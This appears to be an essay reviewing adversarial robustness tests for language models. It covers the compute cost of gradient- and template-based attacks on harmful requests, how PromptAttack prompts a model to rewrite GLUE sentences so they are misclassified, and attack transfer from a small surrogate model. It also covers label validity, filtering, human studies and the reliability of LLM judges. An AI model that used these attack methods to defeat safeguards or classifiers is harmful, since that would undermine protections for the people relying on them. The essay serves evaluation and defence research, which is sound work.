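| Model size (parameters) | Gradient-based: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Gradient-based: success rate | Template-based: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Template-based: success rate |
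|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient-based method, but only 2.8-fold for the template-based one. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against methods that use a lot of computation and little protection against methods that use less. The template-based method's 94% success rate on the largest model supports this.

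The 2.8 probably understates how much compute grows with the size of the target, though, because the FLOP counts include a separate judge model that uses roughly the same compute whatever the target's size. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads every reply to decide whether it is harmful. According to the paper's formula, the smallest Qwen2.5 model uses at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to write a reply, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs must come from the judge. The absolute numbers are doubtful too. The paper gives the judge's average input as about 2,000 tokens, which should take 32 TFLOPs per attempt, far more than the reported total.

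A test on AdvGLUE needs no judge, because the tester already has the correct answers. Without a judge adding a fixed amount of computation to each attempt, the computation per attempt would grow roughly in proportion to the size of the target model, even for a simple method.

The case for measuring computation is clearest when success rates are equal. Against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, all three methods in the study succeeded on every request within ten attempts. But the gradient-based method took 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, 6.4 times the 9.2 TFLOPs the template-based method took.

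The compute needed to reach 50% risk can also hide differences between methods. After Tulu 3's developers fine-tuned it on example conversations, two of the three methods never reached 50%, so the measure was infinite for both, even though their average efficiencies differed by a factor of seven.

FLOPs are only a stand-in for what a tester pays. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore memory speed, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. They also didn't test any private frontier models. Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters those models have, so they can't calculate the FLOPs.

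One of their experiments tested how well attacks found on a small surrogate model work on a larger target. They used the gradient-based method on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where it succeeded 99% of the time, and then tried the resulting attacks on Qwen3 8B, a newer model with 16 times as many parameters. The success rate there was 15%. It rose over the first few attempts and then levelled off, so further computation on the surrogate brought almost no improvement. The experiment covered only one pair of models and used harmful requests, and AdvGLUE's samples transferred to GPT-3.5 more often. Still, it shows that although a small surrogate reduces the computation a test needs, running more computation on it may not make up for never having searched against the target.

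## Can a model write its own adversarial test?

A language model can write altered sentences that change its own answers. Xu and colleagues used PromptAttack to have GPT-3.5 alter sentences from GLUE tasks, which turned 48% of its correct answers into wrong ones, nearly twice AdvGLUE's rate. But PromptAttack allows nine attempts at each sentence, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often GPT-3.5 changes its answer by chance. When other researchers ran all or part of PromptAttack on newer models, it changed fewer than 4% of the answers.

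### How PromptAttack works

PromptAttack replaces the word-by-word search of methods such as TextFooler with a written request to the target model. The request has three parts. The "original input" contains the sentence and its correct label. The "attack objective" is to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label. The "attack guidance" contains one instruction for altering the sentence and another to output only the new sentence.

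Xu and colleagues demonstrate this on a film review from SST-2, which complains that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and the audience can leave:

1. The tester gives GPT-3.5 the review and states that its label is negative.
2. The tester asks for a new sentence with the same meaning that should be classified as positive.
3. The tester tells GPT-3.5 to add at most two characters to the end.
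4. GPT-3.5 returns the review with ":)" after it.
5. A fidelity filter compares the two versions. The review has 16 words, so the smiley changes about 6% of them if it counts as a word.
6. In a separate prompt, the tester asks GPT-3.5 whether the altered review is positive or negative. GPT-3.5 called the original negative, but it calls the version with the smiley positive.

In tasks with two texts, the tester shows the model both but asks it to alter only one, such as the premise in MNLI or the question in QNLI. MNLI has three labels, so the objective lists the two wrong ones, and either counts as a success.

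In another of their examples, GPT-3.5 changed "bad" to "sad", and Xu and colleagues' project page gives the altered review as ending in "really sad movies". Plain-text copies of the paper show "bsad" because they lose the line through the deleted "b", so the change can be misread as a typo. GPT-3.5 swapped one real word for another, so its mistake on this review doesn't show that typos confuse it.

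The filter uses the two measures from AdvGLUE, the word modification rate $h_{\text{word}}$ and the BERTScore $h_{\text{BERT}}$. If $\tilde{x}$ is the version the model wrote for sentence $x$, the test uses

$$x' = \begin{cases}\tilde{x} & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x,\tilde{x}) \le \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{BERT}}(x,\tilde{x}) \ge \tau_2\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The limit $\tau_1$ is 15% for changes to characters and words. Several of the instructions allow two changed words, which can exceed the limit in a short sentence. Sentence-level changes have no such limit and only need to meet the BERTScore threshold. That threshold, $\tau_2$, is the average BERTScore of AdvGLUE's own samples for the task, which is fairly strict, since many of those samples must fall below it. As with the filtered AdvGLUE++ samples, a rejected version nearly always counts as a failed attack.

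### The nine instructions

Xu and colleagues wrote nine instructions, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. Several imitate methods that AdvGLUE's builders used. The few-shot version of PromptAttack adds five pairs of original and altered sentences to the request to show how to follow the instruction. The table gives each instruction's average attack success rate (ASR, in percent) on GPT-3.5 after filtering.

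| Instruction | Modelled on | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | TextBugger | 10.09 | 10.05 |
| Change up to two letters | TextBugger | 14.60 | 16.58 |
| Add up to two characters at the end | new | 8.85 | 10.37 |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK | 3.23 | 6.76 |
| Delete up to two words that add no meaning | new | 5.31 | 8.41 |
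| Add up to two neutral words | new | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Add a meaningless handle at the end | CheckList | 13.70 | 15.23 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | AdvGLUE | 9.57 | 14.96 |
| Change the grammatical structure | SCPN | 11.75 | 16.99 |

No single instruction averaged more than 16.99%, well below AdvGLUE's 25.51%. GPT-3.5's alterations aren't necessarily weaker, because AdvGLUE's search-generated items come from sentences on which a search had already succeeded, whereas PromptAttack starts from GLUE sentences that weren't filtered this way.

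The best average also depends heavily on film reviews. With examples, changing the grammatical structure fooled GPT-3.5 on 48.87% of SST-2 reviews but on only 9% to 13% of the items in the other tasks. Without SST-2, the three character-level instructions average 13.0% with examples and the three sentence-level ones 11.3%, although Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level instructions are the strongest.

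Film reviews may be unusually easy to change by rewriting. The rewriting may also have changed the sentiment, since one rewrite called a film an "exhilarating" endurance challenge and the original contained no such praise. If that version is no longer negative, it is not a valid test of whether a model can still recognize the review as negative.

### Taking the best of nine

PromptAttack's headline results come from its ensemble version. The model follows all nine instructions, and the tester tries each resulting version on it. If any version fools the model, the tester keeps the successful one with the highest BERTScore. If none does, the tester keeps the original. These are the ASRs after filtering, in percent:

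| Target and version | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ensemble | 56.00 | 37.03 | 44.00 | 43.51 | 34.30 | 40.39 | 42.54 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot ensemble | 75.23 | 39.61 | 45.97 | 44.10 | 36.12 | 49.00 | 48.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, ensemble | 66.77 | 23.77 | 63.12 | 70.84 | 34.79 | 45.62 | 50.82 |
| Llama 2 7B, few-shot ensemble | 48.39 | 17.31 | 52.91 | 56.30 | 25.43 | 40.13 | 40.08 |
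| Llama 2 13B, ensemble | 70.44 | 48.73 | 69.94 | 72.06 | 39.63 | 78.41 | 63.20 |
| Llama 2 13B, few-shot ensemble | 75.37 | 46.86 | 67.93 | 68.72 | 35.68 | 76.27 | 61.80 |

On GPT-3.5, the best single instruction had an average success rate of 16.99%, and combining all nine raised it to 48.34%. If the nine had succeeded independently at the rates in the earlier table, at least one would have worked on about 70% of the sentences. The lower figure suggests that the successes overlap, with several instructions working on some sentences and none working on others.

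Counting any failure among the nine fits the worst-case definition of robustness, but it makes the comparison with AdvGLUE uneven. A fairer comparison would use the same source sentences, and the same number of versions of each, for both methods.

The model-written samples do have the clear advantage of reading more naturally. Xu and colleagues applied a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the filter, the few-shot ensemble's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell only slightly, from 48.3% to 47.7%, while AdvGLUE's fell from 25.5% to 18.9%.

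They also published the samples that the few-shot ensemble generated against GPT-3.5 as a dataset called AdvGLUE-GPT. For testing any other model, this is a fixed set built against a surrogate, so it has the same limits as AdvGLUE.

### How many of the failures are due to chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "negative" a probability of 95% will answer "positive" about one time in 20, even if nobody alters the review. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable word, so its answers barely vary.

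Nine attempts give chance errors nine opportunities to count as successes. If a model's answer flips by chance 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the probability of at least one flip is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

A harmless set of alterations would then appear to have an ASR of 37%. That is the highest ASR an average flip rate of 5% can produce if attempts are independent. If all the flips came from a tenth of the sentences, each flipping half the time, the apparent ASR would be only about 10%, because the other sentences would never flip.

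It is unclear which temperature produced the 48.34%. Xu and colleagues say they ran GPT-3.5 with the API's default settings, and OpenAI's default temperature is 1. But in an appendix, beside a list of example sentences, they say that a temperature of 0 reproduces the results. The main experiments may therefore have included random variation that the examples did not.

The paper's results give a rough idea of how much chance could matter. Chance errors should affect all nine instructions about equally, yet replacing words with synonyms changed only 3.23% of GPT-3.5's answers when the request had no examples. Unless the filter rejected most of the synonyms, the rate of chance errors was probably not much higher than that. Nine independent attempts at 3.23% would produce an attack success rate of at most 26%, compared with the measured 42.54% without examples. So chance is unlikely to explain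 the whole result, but it could explain a substantial part.

A simple control would show whether the alterations cause the failures. After the model answers a sentence correctly, the tester asks about the same unaltered sentence nine more times and counts the sentence as a failure if any answer is wrong. If 48% of sentences fail with alterations and 10% fail without them, most of the failures come from the alterations. Xu and colleagues report standard deviations, but these measure variation between prompts, not between repeated answers to the same prompt.

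Running the test at a temperature of 0 removes nearly all of this noise. If a harmless edit then changes the model's answer on a borderline review from right to wrong, the failure is real, because the model would have answered the original correctly if run again.

### Does the model target its own weaknesses?

PromptAttack doesn't require the model to know where it fails, though the title *An LLM Can Fool Itself* suggests the model has some such knowledge. The model writes its nine versions without seeing how it classifies them, and it never revises one that failed. The published experiments also don't include a version of the request without the objective, so GPT-3.5 might have done just as well if the tester had asked only for typos, synonyms and paraphrases.

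*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) compared PromptAttack's word-substitution method with searches that use the target's responses. The tests used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, at a temperature close to 0. The tasks were classifying sentiment (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG-News), and answering yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

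PromptAttack's word substitutions had attack success rates of 0.3% to 3.6%. Two existing searches that used only the model's answers reached 8% to 31%. Formento and colleagues also devised a search that prompts the model to rate its confidence in words, from "lowest" to "highest", and keeps a synonym if it lowers that confidence. This search reached 18% to 46% without using the model's probabilities, which are often unavailable for private models.

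On SST-2 with Llama 3 8B, PromptAttack's substitutions had an attack success rate of 2.2%, compared with 19.7% for the confidence-based search. The two methods used about 21 and 22 queries per review, respectively, so more attempts alone don't explain the difference. The confidence-based search took about ten times as long to run, because it asked the model for up to 20 guesses each time.

These low figures for PromptAttack agree with the original results. The synonym instruction was its weakest on GPT-3.5, with an ASR on SST-2 of 1.4% without examples and 6.4% with them. The experiment shows that feedback from the target makes synonym search much more effective, but it didn't test the other eight instructions.

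Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, ran the full few-shot ensemble with both fidelity filters off, which should have made success easier. They tested it against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, on detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Across the five datasets, the ASR never exceeded 1.15% and was zero in most cases.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer models have become robust to unguided changes such as typos and paraphrases. That may be right, but their tasks also differ from those in GLUE. A typo or an extra smiley seldom makes an obvious spam message look genuine, whereas many film reviews mix praise and criticism. Each non-zero result is also consistent with a single successful attack among roughly 90 to 100 texts. With nine attempts per text, chance errors must have been very rare for these models on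 these tasks.

The researchers then let the models revise a text for up to eight rounds, telling them after each round whether the new version had worked. Their main method reached attack success rates of 47% to 97% on GPT-4o. These rates are hard to interpret because a language model judged whether each text had kept its meaning. The researchers also noticed that altered hateful and toxic texts were often milder than the originals, so some of the new labels may have been correct.

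Neither experiment repeats the original GLUE experiment with newer models. GPT-4o, the most capable target model in either, is more than two years old.

### The score depends on how well the model writes

When a model writes its own test, a low ASR can mean either that the model is robust or that it is bad at altering sentences. Llama 2 7B is a clear example of the second. In the few-shot version, an arrow ("->") separates the original and altered sentence in each example, and the model often copied this format, returning the original, an arrow and an altered version joined together.

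The filter rejected many of these samples, and comparing ASRs before and after filtering shows the effect:

| Target | Examples in the request | ASR before filtering | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | no | 71.73% | 50.82% |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 72.63% | 40.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 59.90% | 42.54% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 59.15% | 48.34% |

The few-shot examples had almost no effect on how often either model was fooled before filtering. They mainly changed how many successful samples passed the filter, lowering the number for Llama 2 7B and raising it for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues describe the few-shot version as having greater attack power, but on GPT-3.5 the gain seems to come from samples that stay closer to the original.

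Differences in writing skill can also distort comparisons between models. When either Llama 2 7B or GPT-3.5 writes the samples for both, GPT-3.5's ASR is 13 to 17 points lower. On samples each model writes for itself with its better version of PromptAttack, the ASR is 50.8% for Llama 2 7B and 48.3% for GPT-3.5, so the two look about equally robust. Most of the gap disappears because GPT-3.5 writes more effective samples, which makes its own test harder.

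A developer could run into the same problem when comparing a new model with its predecessor. If the new model writes better alterations, its ASR could rise even though it has become more robust. Giving every target samples from the same writer or group of writers solves this problem.

Sultana and colleagues also argue that success depends strongly on the writer's ability, but their results are less clear. When GPT-4o wrote the samples for Llama 3 70B, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 48% and 93%. When Llama 3 70B wrote its own, the ASR was higher on all five datasets, ranging from 61% to 100%. Llama 3 70B, the weaker writer, may have done better because it was also worse at checking the samples. In a simpler version of the method, it gave high similarity scores to texts that had lost much of their content. A model that writes, checks and answers its own test can therefore get a high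 ASR because it checks poorly.

A model may also refuse to write the test. Requests for text that a classifier will mislabel can resemble attempts to evade a spam filter, and Sultana and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with such evasion. Refusals need to be reported separately because they can distort the results. Under PromptAttack's rules, a refusal would normally have too low a BERTScore to pass the filter and would count as a failed attack, so a model that always refused would appear perfectly robust. Without a filter, the tester might classify the refusal as if it were the test text and count it as a successful attack.

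### SelfPrompt

PromptAttack still needs a dataset of sentences with known labels. *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead builds its questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In one entry, the subject is Alan Turing, the relation is field of work, and the object is logic.

The tester leaves about a third of the facts unchanged, gives another third a wrong subject or object (Turing's field might become opera), and gives the rest a wrong relation ("logic" might become his position on a sports team). A template or the target model turns each fact into a sentence. The target then rewrites the sentence so that it keeps its meaning but is likely to be misclassified. Finally, the target has to classify the rewritten sentence as true, as having a wrong subject or object, or as having a wrong relation.

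This design supplies labels without new human annotation, and it can produce new questions about a specialised field. Pei and colleagues used one general knowledge graph and two specialised ones, covering medicine and biology. A filter removes rewritten sentences that are not fluent enough or not similar enough to the original. The filter is meant to make tests written by different models comparable, but it doesn't measure how difficult the sentences are.

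The robustness score is harder to defend. If $O$ is the accuracy on the original sentences and $A$ is the accuracy on the altered ones, the score is

$$R = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot A\cdot\left(1-\frac{O^{1.7}}{1.7}\right)\right)$$

Pei and colleagues lower the score for a high $O$ because, for a given $A$, a higher starting accuracy means a larger drop. But the formula also penalises models whose accuracy doesn't drop at all. A model that answered every original and altered sentence correctly would score 0.60. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scored 0.62 on the general knowledge graph, though it answered only 56.8% of the original sentences and 54.9% of the altered ones correctly.

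The accuracies are more informative. Across the three knowledge graphs, the four small models in the main results (two from Google's Gemma 2 series and two from Microsoft's Phi-3 series) lost an average of about three percentage points when the sentences were altered. The largest loss was ten points, and in a few cases accuracy rose slightly. Each result rests on 1,000 altered sentences, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about three points, so many of the individual drops are too small to interpret. The models also answered only 38% to 65% of the original questions correctly, where guessing would get 33%, so many of their errors probably came from not knowing the facts.

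GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored higher than GPT-4o on all three knowledge graphs. Pei and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini later. GPT-4o may instead have written harder alterations for itself, or the formula may have lowered its score because it knew more of the facts. Pei and colleagues did not have one model write the sentences for both, and they did not compare SelfPrompt with PromptAttack or any other robustness test.

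## Does the altered sentence still have its original label?

An attack success rate (ASR) counts every changed answer as a mistake, even when the alteration also changed the correct answer and the model was right to change its own.

Suppose a tester alters 100 film reviews that models A and B both label correctly. Ten of the alterations accidentally reverse the sentiment, but the tester still scores the answers against the original labels. Model A changes its answer on all ten reversed reviews, which is correct but counts as ten successful attacks. It also mislabels 10 of the other 90 reviews, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. Model B keeps its original answer on all ten reversed reviews and mislabels 15 of the other 90, so its ASR is 15%. B appears more robust, although it gives 25 wrong answers and A gives only 10.

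Only a tenth of the altered reviews in this example are invalid, but they account for half of A's apparent failures. This is likely to happen whenever the target is a good model, because it will change its answer on most of the invalid samples and only a few of the valid ones.

### How many samples people accepted

Wang and colleagues report that at least four of five workers agreed on the original label for only around 10% of the samples generated for AdvGLUE. Their detailed figures don't support their conclusion that about 90% either changed the meaning or misled people, because workers never saw most of the rejected samples. The transfer check and the limit on changed words had already removed 77% to 85% of the word-level samples, depending on the task.

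The workers' verdicts on the remaining word-level samples were as follows (rounded):

| Task | Accepted | Fewer than four workers agreed | Workers agreed on a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 47% | 36% | 18% |
| QQP | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| MNLI | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| QNLI | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| RTE | 42% | 32% | 26% |

An acceptance rate of 29% to 47% is much better than 10%, but people still rejected more than half of the samples they saw. The transfer check may have made this worse. If an alteration changes the correct answer, all three surrogates should change their predictions, so invalid samples can pass that check easily.

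Typos preserved the original label much more often than synonyms did. Workers accepted 78% of TextBugger's samples on SST-2 and 65% on MNLI, compared with 37% and 22% of TextFooler's. Readers can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a bad synonym is a real word with a different meaning.

Human review also let some errors through. One published AdvGLUE item began as a pair of Quora questions, one asking whether someone can learn MMA at 26 and the other at 24. The first question was rewritten as "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both now ask about the same age, but the label is still "not duplicate", which seems wrong. Another item changes "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have influenced your life, and the label is still "duplicate". The workers may have read "infected" as a slip, but "not duplicate" would be a reasonable answer if the word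 is taken literally.

### What filtering does to the results

Automatic filters are much cheaper than five workers per sentence, and they can change an ASR dramatically. Xu and colleagues report these results for GPT-3.5, in percent:

| Task | AdvGLUE++, unfiltered | AdvGLUE++, filtered | PromptAttack, unfiltered | PromptAttack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 28.26 | 5.24 | 94.05 | 75.23 |
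| QQP | 37.62 | 8.68 | 49.54 | 39.61 |
| MNLI matched | 34.42 | 6.73 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| MNLI mismatched | 44.57 | 10.05 | 52.00 | 44.10 |
| RTE | 51.78 | 4.17 | 43.39 | 36.12 |
| QNLI | 38.71 | 4.95 | 59.50 | 49.00 |
| Average | 39.23 | 6.64 | 59.15 | 48.34 |

PromptAttack's few-shot ensemble kept about four-fifths of its attack success rate (ASR) after filtering, while AdvGLUE++ kept about a sixth. On RTE, AdvGLUE++ had the higher ASR before filtering, but the ensemble's was almost nine times as high afterwards.

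Xu and colleagues call the unfiltered rates meaningless, and some of the AdvGLUE++ sentences support this view. In one RTE item, "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" became "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green". The other sentence in the pair reports that Phish broke up after a last concert in Vermont. This report entails the original sentence, but a reader could reasonably say that it doesn't entail the garbled one. Xu and colleagues chose this example from samples with low BERTScores, so it doesn't show how common such nonsense is.

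However, the two columns were filtered by different rules. The 15% limit on changed words applied to every AdvGLUE++ sample but not to PromptAttack's sentence-level samples, so a more lenient filter may explain part of PromptAttack's smaller drop.

A large drop also doesn't prove that most of the rejected samples were invalid, because the word limit rejects a short review with two typos even if every reader can still understand it.

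### Is the "exhilarating" review still negative?

One of PromptAttack's published successes began with a negative review of the film *Chelsea Walls*. The reviewer finds "virtually no interesting elements" in it and calls it "a triple-espresso endurance challenge", presumably because viewers need coffee to stay awake. When instructed to change the grammatical structure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the film, "despite lacking any interesting elements", "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge". It then classified its own version as positive.

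The altered sentence probably no longer has its original label. "Exhilarating" is praise, and it makes the espresso sound like a description of the film's energy instead of a cure for boredom. "Despite" also suggests that the second half of the sentence outweighs the first. Some readers might take the line as sarcasm, so five workers could well have disagreed about it. But the sentence isn't plainly negative, so it isn't a clear case of GPT-3.5 misreading a negative review.

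Other published examples have milder versions of the same problem. Asked to add neutral words, GPT-3.5 wrote that an actor "effectively" plugged an irritating character, which sounds like a compliment. In another review, the joke is that robbery may be the only way someone can pay for his next project. GPT-3.5's paraphrase leaves out the robbery, which removes much of the insult.

PromptAttack requests a sentence with a different label, which encourages changes in meaning because they are the easiest way to change the label. Llama 2 7B changed the meaning of "too much of the humor falls flat" by adding a version in which the humor "resonates deeply".

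Taking the best of nine versions makes the problem worse. If each version had an independent 3% chance of changing the correct answer, even a model that labeled every sentence correctly would have an ASR of 24% before filtering.

Xu and colleagues don't report any human check of PromptAttack's samples, so we don't know how many of the successes behind its 48.34% ASR were invalid. Excluding invalid successes would lower the ASR to about 39% if they made up a fifth of all successes, or about 24% if they made up half.

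### Why automatic measures miss a reversed meaning

BERTScore averages over all the words in a sentence, so a single reversed word has little effect on it. Suppose a tester changes one word in a 20-word review. The other 19 words match their counterparts with a similarity of 0.98, slightly below 1 because their context has changed. The new word has the opposite meaning and matches the old one at only 0.60. The score is

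$$\frac{19\times0.98+0.60}{20}\approx0.961$$

Xu and colleagues' threshold for SST-2 is about 0.933, so the reversed review passes. With a good synonym whose similarity is 0.80, the review would score 0.971, only 0.01 higher than the reversed one. With these numbers, the threshold would reject the reversal only in reviews of eight words or fewer.

Opposites can also have a similarity above 0.60, because words such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. The garbled sentence about Phish still had a BERTScore of 0.80.

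A limit on changed words fails for the simpler reason that it ignores what the words mean. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a review's praise for a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". That changes three of the review's 13 words, or 23%, so a 15% limit would reject it. But replacing only "riveting" with "baffling" changes 8% of the words and would pass.

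For questions and statements of fact, an even smaller edit can change the label. Changing 26 to 24 in the MMA question alters only one word, but whether the two questions are duplicates depends on that word.

### What human studies found

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that an alteration had preserved a text's meaning. A score of 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's samples averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, another method that substitutes synonyms, averaged 2.70.

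*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported more favourable results from a human study, in which people still classified the altered texts correctly and considered them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity because people may call two passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

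They then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, added a grammar checker, and ran the search against BERT again:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original settings | Meaning rating, stricter settings | ASR, original settings | ASR, stricter settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
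| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Some of the lost successes were valid, since stricter thresholds also rule out many harmless synonyms, but the drop shows how much TextFooler's success depended on loose thresholds. Removing the threshold for individual words raised the ASR to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two points.

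Loose thresholds can also make one search method look better than another. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for its method than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same strict settings on short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 12.0% compared with 10.6%, though it needed far more queries.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 participants and nine word-level methods. They used only sentiment analysis, so they could ask participants directly whether a text was positive or negative. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

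Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But some of those answers were ordinary mistakes, because people also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts. If they misread altered texts equally often, about 22% of the alterations reversed the sentiment.

Participants gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's samples, which was not significantly below the rate for unaltered texts. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK and 63.5% for PSO (called SememePSO in AdvGLUE). For two other methods it was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. AdvGLUE++ contains samples from TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO, apparently without any human check.

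TextFooler's good results in this study are compatible with its poor results in the one by Morris and colleagues, because an alteration can change what a review says without changing whether it is positive. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike", for example, makes a sentence nonsensical but leaves the praise intact. Entailment and duplicate detection depend on finer details, so alterations that preserve a sentiment label may not preserve the label in those tasks.

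AdvGLUE's workers accepted only 37% of TextFooler's samples on SST-2, which is harder to explain. The requirement for four of five votes can't fully account for it, because about 85% of samples would pass if each worker independently had an 86% chance of choosing the original label. AdvGLUE's samples had also fooled three models, which may have selected for alterations that changed the sentiment. SST-2's sentences are much shorter than many of the reviews Dyrmishi and colleagues used, so one bad synonym affects the meaning more.

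*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, also found that most methods fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural text and didn't properly preserve the label. Unnatural text can still keep its original label, since a review full of typos can look altered and still be clearly negative.

### Doubtful labels in GLUE itself

Some labels may be wrong before anyone alters the sentence. After training AdvGLUE's workers, Wang and colleagues tested them on 100 more unaltered GLUE examples per task:

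| Task | Average worker agreed with GLUE's label | Majority vote agreed with GLUE's label |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.2% | 95% |
| QQP | 86.4% | 90% |
| MNLI | 80.4% | 85% |
| QNLI | 85.6% | 91% |
| RTE | 85.8% | 92% |

Even a majority vote differed from GLUE's labels on 5% to 15% of the examples. This is only indirect evidence of label errors, because Wang and colleagues treated GLUE's labels as correct and didn't investigate the disagreements. Some may come from hard questions or careless workers. With 100 examples per task, each figure also has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points.

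A wrong label affects the ASR only if the model's prediction for the original sentence matches it. Suppose GLUE labels a review positive when it is really negative, and the model also predicts "positive". If a typo then changes the prediction to "negative", the tester counts a successful attack, although the prediction has gone from wrong to right. AdvGLUE's human review should remove most such cases among the samples it covered, because at least four workers had to choose GLUE's label. AdvGLUE++ and PromptAttack don't have that protection.

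### Language models as judges

A language model could replace the workers by reading the original and altered sentences and deciding whether the label still applies. If a 70-billion-parameter model used 200 tokens for each judgement, checking 4,978 samples would take about $1.4\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or six minutes at the GPU speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, compared with about 100 hours for the human reviewers. Whether the model would agree with careful people matters more than how long it takes, but there seems to be little published evidence on that exact question.

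In a related example, *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used one language model to rewrite 45 prompts so that another, Llama 3.1 8B, would give a faulty reply. Three larger models then judged whether each reply broke a written description of correct behaviour, and a fourth settled disagreements.

Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the replies, which sounds reassuring. But the judges called 90% to 97% of the replies failures, so they would have agreed often even if they had voted at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

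$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For one pair of judges, $P_o$ was 0.867 and $P_e$ was 0.873, which gives a kappa of about −0.05. The other pairs had kappas of −0.05 and −0.11.

Khandelwal points out that when nearly all the replies are failures, a kappa near zero doesn't prove the judges are unreliable, but it does mean the 80% to 87% agreement is weak evidence that they are reliable. The percentages also fit the pilot's 30 prompts better than the full 45. For example, three "pass" votes are reported as 10%, which matches three out of 30, while three out of 45 would be 7%.

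The judges also didn't check whether a rewritten prompt still had its original correct answer. Khandelwal fixed the description of correct behaviour before the rewriting began, and some rewrites added conflicting requirements. One prompt asked for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. The judges disagreed about the reply, and it is unclear what a fully correct reply would have been. Nobody has independently checked the descriptions, and the study doesn't compare the judges with people.

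Even a judge that is usually accurate can distort an ASR if it makes the same mistakes as the target. Suppose 100 altered reviews fool the target, and 80 of them are valid. A judge that makes random errors on 10% of reviews would keep 72 of the valid reviews and 2 of the invalid ones. But if half of the valid reviews also fool the judge, it will mark their labels as changed and discard 40 real failures. In the extreme case, a tester who used the target as the judge, with the same prompt and no randomness, would discard every successful review and report an ASR of zero.

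A judge that is too lenient towards altered text inflates the attack success rate instead, as Llama 3 70B did in Sultana and colleagues' tests. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In AdversaBench, Llama 3.3 70B, which belongs to the same model family as the target, wrote most of the altered prompts and also served as a judge.

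## What would an effective and efficient test have to do?

An effective robustness test finds the target model's own weaknesses and counts only real failures. An efficient one does this with few enough resources that testers can repeat it for each new model. The different shortcomings of AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and PromptAttack suggest seven requirements.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
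| Search against the target itself | The model looks robust because the tester tried only other models' weaknesses |
| Keep labels valid | Correct answers count as failures |
| State the budget | The model looks robust because the search was short |
| Control for chance errors | Random changes of answer count as successful attacks |
| Allow fair comparison between models | One model gets harder sentences than another |
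| Be repeatable | Another team gets a different result and can't find out why |
| Use tasks that people give to current models | A good score doesn't carry over to real use |

AdvGLUE involves no search against the target, while PromptAttack has no human check and no control for chance errors.

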